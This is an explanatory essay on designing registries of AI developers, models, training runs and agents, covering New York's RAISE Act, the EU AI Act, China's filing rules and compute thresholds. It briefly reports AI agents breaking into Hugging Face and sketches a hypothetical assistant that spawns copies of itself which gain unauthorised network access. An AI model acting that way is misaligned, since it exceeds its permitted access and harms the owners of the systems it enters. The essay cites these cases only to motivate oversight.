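# How to design registries of AI models, training runs and agents that cover what they should

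## What an AI registry is and what coverage means

An AI registry is an official or shared list of AI developers, models, training runs or agents, with a record for each. Some are compulsory and others voluntary. A government that keeps one can look up which systems exist, who is responsible for each one and how to contact that person. China announced a national registry of algorithms in 2021, and the EU's AI Act provides for a database of systems it classes as high-risk. New York has opened registration for large developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. Those developers must register by 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

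The usefulness of any such list depends on its coverage, which is the share of the things it should list that have a correct and current record in it.

### What a registry does

The company register is a good model for an AI registry. A company doing business in a US state has to file its name, an address and the name of an agent who will accept legal papers. Anyone with a claim against the company can use that record to start a lawsuit without having to find the shareholders. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) defines registration more generally as the requirement that a person, company, property or product be known to a government agency before it can legally take part in a jurisdiction. Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, traces the practice to early states that mapped plots of land to find out who owed tax on them, and to the Qin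 dynasty, which imposed surnames from the fourth century BCE. Registers of guilds, companies, cars, pesticides and medical devices came later. Registration lets officials at a distance see what only locals knew before, which the political scientist James Scott calls legibility.

When Hadfield wrote, the United States had no register specific to AI, and most of what governments knew about frontier models came from what companies chose to disclose. The lack of a register also matters after an accident. In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Investigators eventually traced the agents to OpenAI, but Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) warn that a victim would have nobody to sue if a malicious deployer covered its tracks, or if an agent with no human behind it ran on poorly monitored machines.

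### Model stores, directories and licences

Software engineers also use "model registry" to mean a company's internal record of its own models, as the research group Convergence Analysis points out in its 2024 review of AI regulation. For example, MLflow, a tool for managing machine-learning projects, includes a "centralized model store" that tracks a company's models and the experiment that produced each version. Such a store can hold thousands of entries without any authority seeing one. It does help official registration indirectly, since a developer that tracks its own versions can fill in an official form accurately.

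A directory helps software find services. The MCP Registry, for example, lists servers, which are programs that offer tools or data to AI applications through a common standard. Model Context Protocol (2025), the project behind the standard, announced the registry as a way to make these servers easier to find and connect to. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compares five such systems on security, authentication, scalability and maintainability. It did not need to compare them on completeness, because a service missing from a directory mostly hurts the provider who wanted customers. A publisher in the MCP Registry proves control of an account on the code-sharing site GitHub and, for some names, of an internet domain. This stops a stranger from publishing under Microsoft's name, but it does not provide a court with a named person and an address.

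*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes registration from licensing, which determines who may engage in an activity and lets a regulator remove a product that fails the conditions. The registry it proposes would mainly collect information that developers already have. In practice, the distinction can blur. Hadfield observes that if buyers must check that a model is registered, suspending its registration works as an "off-switch". An authority that can remove a model from the register only for a missing or false filing is still running a registry, but if it can remove a model because of its capabilities, the scheme is close to licensing, and developers will take that into account when deciding whether to file.

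### What gets one entry

The registrable unit is the kind of thing that gets one entry. Suppose somebody asks an assistant on their phone to find a cheaper electricity contract. Five different units are involved:

- The developer is the company that built the underlying AI, for instance OpenAI.
- The model is the trained program that produces the answers, such as GPT-4.
- The training run is the computation in a data centre, months earlier, that set the model's parameters (the numbers it works with).
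- The agent product is the contract-switching assistant as the company offers it to all its customers.
- The agent instance is the one copy that starts when this customer taps the button and stops when the new contract is signed.

Developers are the easiest to list. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that frontier AI statutes should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. Models are harder to list because there is no settled definition of what counts as a separate model. "GPT-3" was a family of eight models at publication, ranging in size over three orders of magnitude, and McKernon and colleagues counted at least fifty under that heading by 2024.

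Instances are hard even to count. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in 2030 in which a user lets an assistant fix a slow internet connection. The assistant spawns seventeen copies of itself, which consult agents built on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI comes to the door about unauthorised access to a defence contractor's network, and some of the agents no longer exist. A register of instances has to settle whether the assistant and its copies are one agent or eighteen before anyone can say what share of instances it holds. It also needs to record more than a serial number. In the scheme that *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) sets out, registration ties each agent to an identified legal person, because an identifier alone would establish only that some AI agent was involved.

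A coverage figure means little without a stated unit, because a registry could list every frontier developer in the world but no agents.

### The proposals of 2023 and 2024

The idea of a registry for frontier models goes back to *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023), a short commentary published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, in July 2023, four months after the release of GPT-4. Governments would use the registry to learn who was training the most sophisticated generative models and whether the models' use might break export controls or other laws. Developers would describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would keep the model itself and the data files. They would disclose this information to the government in confidence, whereas the EU's draft law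 of the time included a public database. Models would not have to pass any test to be registered.

The commentary set the threshold near and slightly above GPT-4's capabilities. Hadfield later explained that the threshold marked the point at which the government lost visibility into AI models, and was never an estimate of where danger starts. The registry was also meant to train its own staff, giving the government a core group of people who understood the technology. To make developers comply, the proposal would make it unlawful to deploy or use an unregistered model.

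McKernon and colleagues turned this into a full design in September 2024. Hadfield was a co-author, and Cuéllar and O'Reilly collaborated on it, so the agreement between the two documents is not independent support for either. The report gives four aims: to let governments monitor capabilities and risks, to help them pinpoint the models that a rule applies to, to give future rules something to build on, and to develop expertise in the public sector. The record itself would be much longer than in 2023. Besides the developer's legal identity and emergency contacts, it would include:

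- the number of parameters, a high-level description of the architecture, and how much of the model is open to the public;
- the compute, hardware and data used in training, with the type and origin of the data;
- security measures, the model's functions, and the results of whatever evaluations the developer had run;
- how the developer monitors the model after release.

A model would qualify if it met any of several conditions. The example thresholds were 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, 10¹⁴ tokens of training data, or 10¹² parameters active while the model runs. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and tokens are the word fragments that a language model processes. A much lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP applied to models that were trained mainly on data from high-risk areas, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or that were shown to make work in those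 areas easier. McKernon and colleagues chose the numbers to exclude every model deployed before January 2024 and include the next generation.

Under McKernon and colleagues' proposal, developers would register a model before giving the public access to it. Similar models could share a family entry, much as the US Food and Drug Administration lets drugs that differ only in dose strength share one. A new version would need a full submission if it exceeded the family's highest figure for size, compute, data or a dangerous capability by about 20%. Otherwise, the developer would only need to submit its name. Developers would confirm or correct each entry twice a year. The US Commerce Department had just proposed quarterly reports, which McKernon and colleagues thought would keep labs under constant administrative pressure for little extra safety information. They thought yearly updates would leave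 records out of date.

McKernon and colleagues are fairly open that some of these choices give up some coverage for convenience. A model can do harm before release if its developers lose control of it in testing or somebody steals its weights (the file containing its parameters). They still chose public deployment as the trigger for registration, because earlier registration would need far more government infrastructure and yield less reliable information.

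### Coverage as a product of four shares

A dangerous system can be missing from a register, for practical purposes, in four ways. The law may not apply to it. The law may apply, but nobody files. Somebody may file a record that is wrong. Or the record was right once and has gone out of date. Coverage is what is left after all four:

coverage = (dangerous systems within legal scope) × (in-scope systems filed) × (filed records that are correct) × (correct records that are current)

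Each factor is a share of what survived the one before, so the factors multiply whether or not the causes of loss are related. The starting population is everything dangerous that the register exists to list, even if the drafters of the law failed to describe it. Measuring only from the legal scope downwards would hide the first loss, which is whatever the legal scope leaves out.

Take 1,000 dangerous systems and four respectable-looking shares, invented for illustration.

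| Step | Share | Systems left | Lost at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within legal scope | 0.90 | 900 | 100 |
| Filed | 0.80 | 720 | 180 |
| Correct | 0.85 | 612 | 108 |
| Current | 0.90 | 551 | 61 |

The product, 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.90, is 0.55. Although every share is at least 0.80, the register fails for 449 systems out of 1,000. Its keepers could truthfully report that four in five of the systems covered by the law had filed. If every in-scope system filed and the other shares stayed the same, coverage would still reach only 0.69. To get to 0.90 overall, the four shares would have to average more than 0.97.

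The 2024 design shows how each loss could arise. Its compute threshold leaves out a general-purpose model that reaches the same abilities with less computation, unless the model meets one of the other conditions. McKernon and colleagues accepted that the criteria would need continual revision for this reason. The design also leaves out models that a company uses only internally. Developers have reasons not to file, including the time it takes and the wish to avoid further regulation. The correctness of an entry depends largely on the developer's own account. Entries can also become outdated, since a change made the day after a twice-yearly confirmation can go unrecorded for almost six months.

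The share of records counted as correct depends on how strict the auditor is. A slightly wrong parameter count probably should not disqualify a record, but an emergency phone number that no longer works should if the register is meant for contacting people. Two auditors could report quite different coverage for the same register unless they first agree on which fields must be correct.

A worse problem with the headline number is that it gives every system equal weight. Hadfield and colleagues expected in 2023 that most if not all compliance would come from people who mean no harm. If they were right, the 180 unfiled systems in the example are more dangerous on average than the 720 filed ones, and 0.55 overstates the protection. Their commentary presents this pattern as an advantage, because the police could look at whoever failed to register. But that works only if the authority has another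 way to learn that the unregistered system exists.

### Why older registers serve as evidence

AI registers are too new to supply real values for most of these shares, so the best evidence comes from older registers of music rights, company ownership, legal entities, phones and medical devices, which have had years to accumulate gaps and errors. The comparison is weak in places. A regulator can buy a car or a medical device and test it, as Hadfield notes, while the most advanced models stay inside the companies that build them. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can easily copy them, and a developer can alter a model overnight without changing its name. Older registers of physical goods may therefore overstate how well a register of models or agents can work. Company registers probably understate how well a register of developers can work, because they have to keep up with millions of firms,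 many of them tiny or dormant, whereas McKernon and colleagues counted only a handful of labs able to build frontier models in 2024.

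## Which developers and models must register

In late 2026, New York State, the European Union and China have the main compulsory schemes. New York registers companies, the EU registers certain uses of AI and separately collects notices about the largest models, and China registers services offered to the public.

| Scheme | Trigger | Content | Timing | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, large developers | Revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP | Company names, addresses, owners, contacts | From 1 January 2027; renewal every two years or on a material change | $1,000 a day |
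| EU, high-risk systems | A use listed in the AI Act, such as hiring or credit scoring | Provider, system, purpose, countries of sale | Before release, from 2 December 2027 | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU, largest models | Training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP, or a Commission decision | Notice showing that the model qualifies | Within two weeks; in force since August 2025 | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
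| China, generative AI services | A public service that could sway opinion or mobilise people | Security assessment and description of the algorithm | In practice before launch | Suspension, and fines of up to 100,000 yuan |

### New York registers companies

From 1 January 2027, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This registration duty is in section 1428, published as the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of the Act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

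A company counts as a large frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The amendment added the revenue test; the first version had defined large developers by their compute, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. California's frontier law, SB 53, uses the same two thresholds, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that most of its duties apply only to developers that meet both. However, SB 53 relies on published documents and incident reports and creates no register.

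In a short disclosure statement, a developer gives every name it trades under, the addresses of its main and New York offices, and three contacts who will answer government inquiries. A privately held company must also list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it, or did in the past five years. A company with a publicly traded parent lists only owners of 50% or more. A private lab that goes public could therefore have no owners to list, even if none of its large shareholders has sold.

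Developers do not have to list their models in the statement. They must renew it whenever ownership of "the frontier model" changes hands, yet it has no field for recording the sale. The state's AI office may be able to fix this without new legislation by asking for a list of models, since section 1428 lets it prescribe the form and requires developers to supply whatever information it requests.

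The new office opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported in September that the office had just found a deputy director. The attorney general's separate enforcement unit was still hiring in mid-November, according to EconoTimes.

Section 1428 takes effect on 1 January, and from then the office must publish a list of filers, without their contact details. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out that neither the law nor the state's announcement names a company that has to register. There is therefore no official list of companies that should register to compare with the list of filers. Anyone who wants one will have to work out which companies pass both tests, and revenue is much easier to look up than training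 compute.

### The EU registers uses and collects notices about models

Article 71 of the EU's AI Act sets up a public database for AI systems with high-risk uses. These uses, listed in an annex, include sorting job applicants, scoring credit, marking exams and deciding who gets public benefits. Under Article 49, the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) must register itself and the system before release. Public bodies that use such a system must also register their use of it. Police, migration and border-control systems go into a section that the public cannot see, and national authorities keep the entries for critical infrastructure.

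Registration under this scheme does not depend on training compute. A small model that ranks job applicants must be registered, but a frontier chatbot need not be if its provider does not intend it for any listed use.

Article 49 requires providers to register even the systems they claim are exempt, with a short explanation. A provider may claim an exemption if it decides that its system poses no significant risk even though the system's use is on the list. For example, the software might only convert CVs into a common format before a recruiter reads them. A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption.

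To reduce paperwork, the European Commission proposed deleting this duty in November 2025. Providers would still have had to document their reasoning and show it to an authority on request, but an authority can only request the reasoning for an exemption if it knows that a provider claimed one. Under the Act, market inspectors are to use the database when choosing what to check. Without these entries, they couldn't use it to distinguish a wrongly exempted system from one clearly outside the list. The EU's amending law of 2026 kept the duty but simplified the content of the entries. I think this improves coverage for little effort, since the authority needs only a few lines from each provider to know where to look for misclassified systems.

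Registration has not really started. The same amendment postponed the duties for listed uses to 2 December 2027. The Commission has a proof-of-concept version of the database, but it appears to hold test entries rather than real registrations. Even then, the database will fill slowly after the duties begin, because most systems already on the market by that date stay outside the rules until their design changes significantly.

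The EU has separate rules for large models. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on grounds such as its benchmark results or its number of business users; New York's law has no such provision. The EU duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

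Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets, but it sets no date for the first edition. The notices go only to the Commission, so researchers and foreign regulators cannot use this part of the scheme to look anything up until the list is published.

### China registers services and has app stores check

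China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could sway public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. In practice most public chatbots meet that description, because the authorities read it broadly and a provider gains little by disputing their reading.

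Filing here is close to licensing because it depends on the model's answers. A 2024 technical standard calls for providers to test their model on a bank of at least 2,000 questions and to get acceptable answers at least 90% of the time.

China has a lighter procedure for companies that build an application on someone else's filed model. They register with a provincial office and must display the underlying model's name and filing number in the app or on its product page. Outsiders can therefore trace a product to its underlying model, which they cannot do from the New York statement.

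App stores do much of the checking in China. The country's rules on synthetic media, in force since January 2023, require them to verify an app's filing and security assessment, and to refuse or remove an app that lacks them. This works well for ordinary consumer apps, but it doesn't cover services that people reach through a website or software that one company sells directly to another.

By the end of 2024, the Cyberspace Administration had recorded 302 filed services, 238 of them new that year, and provincial offices had registered another 105 applications. The number of filed services reached 346 by March 2025. These are the largest official totals of any scheme here, but the regulator publishes no estimate of how many services should have filed, so the totals cannot show whether coverage is 95% or 50%.

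### Where to draw the compute line

New York's register depends on 10²⁶ FLOP being a good test of which models matter. In December 2026 Anthropic, one of the companies the register was written for, gave a strong reason to doubt that. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute the company uses. He said most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and some took much less. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology news site, gives the fullest account of the statement.

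*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post citing a clarification by McCandlish, reports that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage. New York's definition also includes this later training, so the models fall below the legal threshold on a measure close to the one in the law.

Anthropic did not say which of its models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. In a reply to the same post, Vladimir Nesov guesses that the largest, Mythos and Fable, took more and that several versions of Opus took less. If he is right, Anthropic would still have to register in New York, but only because of its largest models.

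McCandlish also argues that relying on the 10²⁶ compute threshold alone left the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents outside regulation. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, likewise reported that SB 53 did not apply. But the threshold may not be the only reason. New York's law, which closely follows California's, defines a critical safety incident mainly by death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm, so a break-in that injured nobody might not have had to be reported even if the model had been far above 10²⁶.

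When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called the threshold of 10²⁶ operations a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for the models of large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do, so the change would cover more of its models.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the proposed 10²⁵ FLOP threshold on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that the leading models take about 10²⁷ FLOP, so the threshold is about a hundred times too low and would cover smaller companies with less capable systems. The cost of compliance would favor large companies, because small ones could not absorb it. By this argument, Anthropic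 could benefit from the rule it is asking for, even though the rule would burden it too.

The estimate of a hundredfold gap looks too high given McCandlish's statement. If models that advanced the frontier took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, then 10²⁵ is within a factor of ten of some of the most capable models on the market.

Keeping the revenue test would answer the part of Sacks's objection about startups. Anthropic's proposal concerns large developers, and a company with $20 million in revenue would not have to register in New York whether the compute threshold were 10²⁶, 10²⁵ or 10²⁰. However, the New York State Senate's text of the amended law requires every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to publish a report on each new frontier model and to report critical incidents within 72 hours. If the legislature only changed 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ in the definition, some startups would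 take on those duties. Sacks's objection therefore has some force against an amendment that lowers the threshold for every duty, but almost none against one that lowers it only for registration.

A revenue test can also miss labs that run on investors' money for years. Safe Superintelligence, for example, raised billions of dollars without a product on sale. Such a lab could train a model far above 10²⁶ and not have to register. The test also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so it can be slow to cover a company whose sales double every few months. A designer could instead require a developer to register if it earns more than $500 million or spends more than a set amount on compute.

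### A line that catches too many models and misses capable ones

Another objection to a low threshold is that it will cover too many models. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (April 2025), Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10²⁶. They also found that the number of new models above a fixed threshold would grow faster each year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, similarly concluded that regulators will have to cope with many qualifying models or keep raising the threshold. If outsiders have been overestimating other labs' compute as they did Anthropic's, these forecasts are probably somewhat high.

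Three hundred models is a very small number for a register, and a clerk could keep the entries up to date with a spreadsheet and a telephone. The worry about covering too many models makes sense for a regulator that has to evaluate every model above the threshold.

Raising the compute threshold to limit the number of registered models would also leave more models with dangerous capabilities unregistered. As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach a given capability, so even a fixed threshold misses a growing number of capable models, though it catches more models in total. Kumar and Manning's alternative, a threshold that follows the largest training run to date, would hold the count at about 14 to 16 models a year, but the threshold would rise while the compute needed for a dangerous model falls.

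*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that a compute threshold should serve as a first filter to pick out models for notification and closer examination, and that regulators should update it and add other measures. Registration is this kind of first step. A developer who registers a model unnecessarily has only filled in a form, but the government may never hear of a model that is wrongly left out. This is a reason to set the registration threshold low, perhaps at 10²⁵ or below, even if the legislature keeps the expensive duties at 10²⁶. New York's law uses one definition for all its duties, so nobody can lower the threshold for registration without reopening the argument about safety reports.

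Someone also needs the power to change the threshold. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold without new legislation. California's legislature considered giving the state's attorney general a similar power over which developers the law covers, but removed it from the bill in response to opposition, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A state department now makes yearly recommendations instead. New York's office must include any recommended updates in an annual report. The first report covers the period up to January 2028, which is slow judging by the pace of change in 2026.

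Replacing compute with another single number would not solve much. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed that labs pace their work by pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that this loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. A register that used pretraining loss as its trigger would miss models that became dangerous during reinforcement learning.

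### Registering the company or each model

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for entity-based regulation in a paper published by the Carnegie Endowment. They say a model's training compute is a poor guide to its risk, especially now that developers get large improvements from later training and from letting a model think for longer. Much of what a regulator cares about also depends on the company, such as how well it guards its weights, what it does with models it hasn't released, and whether its staff can raise concerns. They would therefore choose which companies to regulate by a feature such as yearly spending on AI research and development. This approach also suits a register, since companies are easier to list than models.

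New York's law registers companies, but a company must register only if it has a qualifying model. A hypothetical developer has $2 billion in revenue and five models on the market. One was trained with 3×10²⁶ FLOP and the other four with between 2×10²⁵ and 8×10²⁵ FLOP each.

- In New York the developer registers because of its one large model. It must publish a report on that model, and the other four appear nowhere.
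- With the line at 10²⁵, it would file the same statement but publish five reports.
- If the largest model had taken 9×10²⁵, the developer would not have to register in New York at all.

The first case is roughly Anthropic's position if Nesov's guess is right. New York could truthfully report that its register covers 100% of large frontier developers, even though only one in five of this developer's models has any record under the law. The last case is more worrying, because better training methods could take a company out of the register while its models become more capable. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports that critics of SB 53 fear companies will deliberately stay just under the threshold. McCandlish's statement suggests that a company could also end up there unintentionally, just by improving its training methods.

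A purely entity-based trigger would fix this, since developers would have to register because of their size, however they trained their models. But a list of companies lacks basic information about their models. If a hospital found that a model gives dangerous advice on drug doses, the state would have to rely on the developer to say which other products use it. New York's reports on individual models contain some of the missing information, such as release dates, intended uses and restrictions, but each developer publishes them on its own website and may include them in a longer document.

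I think it is better to base registration on company size and have each registrant list its models down to a much lower compute threshold, say 10²⁴ FLOP. Listing a model would create no further duties, so developers would have little reason to argue about what counts as a model or to keep a training run just under the threshold. Similar models could share a family entry, as McKernon and colleagues proposed. Small companies would not have to register, even if they trained a modest model on data about viruses. Covering them would require a separate condition for high-risk training data, like the 10²³ FLOP threshold in McKernon and colleagues' design.

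### Fine-tuned and distilled models

Many systems in use started as another developer's model. A company can fine-tune a finished model by training it a little further, often with a tiny fraction of the original compute. New York adds this later training to the original run when it measures a model. But a company counts as a frontier developer there only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations. A company that fine-tunes a very large open model for a week therefore does not seem to become a frontier developer, even if the fine-tuning removes all of the model's safety training.

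The EU has a different rule with nearly the same effect. Guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025 treat a company that modifies a model as the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3×10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP of further training, which very few companies could afford. The rule keeps thousands of trivial variants out of the notices, but it also excludes dangerous ones, because removing a model's refusals takes very little compute.

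Developers that modify their own models get more discretion. New York requires a new report for a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model, but each large developer writes its own criteria for when a modification is substantial, so two companies could make the same change and only one would have to report it. McKernon and colleagues' limit of about 20% growth was crude, but it would apply equally to all developers.

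In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, giving it much of the larger model's ability for much less compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* lists distillation, synthetic data and reasoning training among the methods that compute-based rules often fail to account for. If a developer spends 10²⁶ FLOP on a teacher model and 10²⁴ on a student, the student looks like a minor model when only its own compute is counted, even though it could not have been made without the teacher.

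The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model, if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. The amended definition has no such clause. The omission makes little difference to the company register when one developer trains both models, because that developer must already register for the original model. But when a different company distills the model, perhaps without permission, neither that company nor its model has to appear in the register.

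China's scheme has less trouble with both kinds of derived model because filing depends on what a service does for the public, not on how much compute went into it. A distilled chatbot with a million users has to file like any other. A register of models could include a field for the model each entry derives from, so that a regulator who finds a fault in a teacher model could trace it to the registered student models.

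### Models that stay inside the company

A developer may use its most capable model for months before anyone else can, or may never release it. McKernon and colleagues left such models out by requiring registration only once a model is publicly released. New York's Section 1428 requires a company to register if it develops or operates a frontier model in the state, even if the model is unreleased.

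Almost no information about an unreleased model becomes public in New York. The state requires a report only when a developer deploys a model, that is, makes it available to a third party. Access given mainly for development or evaluation does not count. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months, but these summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. The AI office may therefore learn of an unreleased model from a summary, while the published register would show only the company's name.

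The EU AI Act's duties for models generally begin when a provider puts a model on the market. Its preamble excludes models that a company uses purely for internal processes, as long as they are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights. China's 2023 rules on generative AI exclude companies that develop or use it without offering it to the public. A lab could therefore run thousands of copies of an unreleased model on its own research without having any duties under either set of rules.

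## Registering training runs before a model exists

A government that registers only released models learns about each one after its developer has built it. Registering training runs would give officials some warning before a model exists, and would also cover models that are never released.

A large training run is also harder to hide than a finished model, which is a file that can fit on a hard drive. *Verifying Rules on Large-Scale NN Training via Compute Monitoring* (2023), an early proposal for checking up on developers, points out that such a run needs so many specialised chips that it leaves a physical and logistical trail.

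*Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, acknowledges that a notice filed before training is of limited use for judging how dangerous a model will be, because there is nothing to test yet. But the notice does give the authority time to prepare. If setting up an evaluation takes four weeks, officials need to hear of the model at least four weeks before it is ready.

McKernon and colleagues preferred to wait for deployment partly because earlier information is less reliable. This applies more to a model's abilities than to its compute. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), frontier companies probably track their compute meticulously, and pretraining, the long first stage of training, takes months of planning and reserved hardware. A developer should therefore be able to state the site, number of chips, planned compute and expected dates before training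 starts.

Some runs fail, and others produce several models. Each entry needs an outcome field where the developer later names the resulting models or notes that it abandoned the run. Otherwise the registry would accumulate runs that nobody can match to a model.

### Estimating the compute

For most language models, training compute is roughly:

compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter needed to train on one token. Processing the token takes about two, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. The formula counts only active parameters because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token.

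Training a model with 4×10¹¹ active parameters on 2×10¹³ tokens takes 6 × (4×10¹¹) × (2×10¹³) = 4.8×10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and below New York's 10²⁶. If the model had 2×10¹² parameters in total and an official used that number by mistake, the result would be 2.4×10²⁶ FLOP, and the model would appear to be over both thresholds.

The formula is fairly accurate. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06×10²⁵ FLOP from a more detailed calculation in *Training Compute Thresholds*.

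A second method multiplies the number of chips, the running time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed it achieves in practice. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At 40% of that speed, 10,000 chips perform 4×10¹⁸ FLOP per second, so the example run takes 1.2×10⁷ seconds, or about 139 days. Registering it at the start would give the government more than four months' notice, plus whatever time the developer spends on later training and testing.

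### What the count includes

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning. The model attempts a task, such as a coding problem, many times. A program grades the attempts, and further training makes the successful approaches more likely. *Training Compute Thresholds* cites an estimate that DeepSeek spent about 20% of its compute for R1, an early reasoning model, on this stage. That was in early 2025, and the share is probably higher for many 2026 models.

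With reinforcement learning, the total compute depends on the counting rules, because the developer may discard most of the model's attempts. In a hypothetical case, a developer pretrains a model with 10¹¹ active parameters on 1.5×10¹³ tokens. The model then generates 5×10¹² tokens of attempts, and the developer trains it on the best tenth. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes six.

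| Compute, in units of 10²⁴ FLOP | Counting all attempts | Counting only the attempts kept |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Generating attempts | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Training on the best tenth | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total | 10.3 | 9.4 |

The developer must notify the EU under the first rule but not under the second. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) favour the first. They count the compute used to generate private training data, including discarded samples. The same logic should apply to failed attempts in reinforcement learning. *Training Compute Thresholds* would treat generating general-purpose synthetic data as separate from training, partly because a developer can reuse the data for other models.

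The Commission's guidelines leave out several kinds of compute, including safety tests, failed experiments, the training of separate models that grade answers, and the training of a teacher model used in distillation. Leaving out safety tests is sensible, since a developer near the threshold would otherwise have a reason to run fewer of them. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) says a counting standard should avoid such disincentives, be practical, and be hard to game. The guidelines also exclude compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, so a developer could lower its count by publishing the data.

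Even with clear rules, the compute figure is approximate, and the guidelines accept an estimate accurate to within 30%. A developer could report 8×10²⁴ FLOP in good faith when the true figure was 1.04×10²⁵, and so never send a notice. This is another reason to set the threshold for registration well below the one for other duties.

### The US reporting duty of 2023

The United States was early to require reports on training runs. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report ongoing and planned training, how they protected their models' weights, and the results of safety tests. The threshold was 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

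The order also required companies to report the existence and location of any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second, about 100,000 H100 chips. Cloud companies were to identify foreign customers who trained highly capable models on their machines and report that training to the Commerce Department. The example run of 4.8×10²⁵ FLOP would have been below the model threshold. It would also have been below the cluster threshold, because its 10,000 chips have a combined peak of about 10¹⁹ operations per second.

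In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required companies to file the reports every quarter, covering qualifying activity that was under way or planned for the next six months. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished the rule, and Congress had not passed a replacement by early December 2026. Because a president can revoke an executive order without Congress, a lasting register of training runs probably needs a statute.

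### The EU's two-week deadline

Article 52 of the AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission "without delay" and at most two weeks after its model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met". The second condition makes this a duty to report training runs. In the worked example, the model passes 10²⁵ FLOP on day 29 of its 139-day training run. If the deadline ran only from then, the notice could arrive as late as day 43.

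Under the guidelines, providers should estimate the total before the large pretraining run begins, and notify within two weeks if the estimate is over the threshold. The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method. A provider whose estimate is under the threshold has to keep monitoring its compute in case the total later goes over.

It is not obvious when a developer "knows". *Training Compute Thresholds* describes a typical project, in which developers plan their infrastructure three to twelve months before training, when the final compute is still very uncertain, and run small experiments two to six weeks before. It recommends a first notice once the developer has committed its hardware, which it places a few days to four weeks before training. The developer would file more detail when training ends and again when the model is final.

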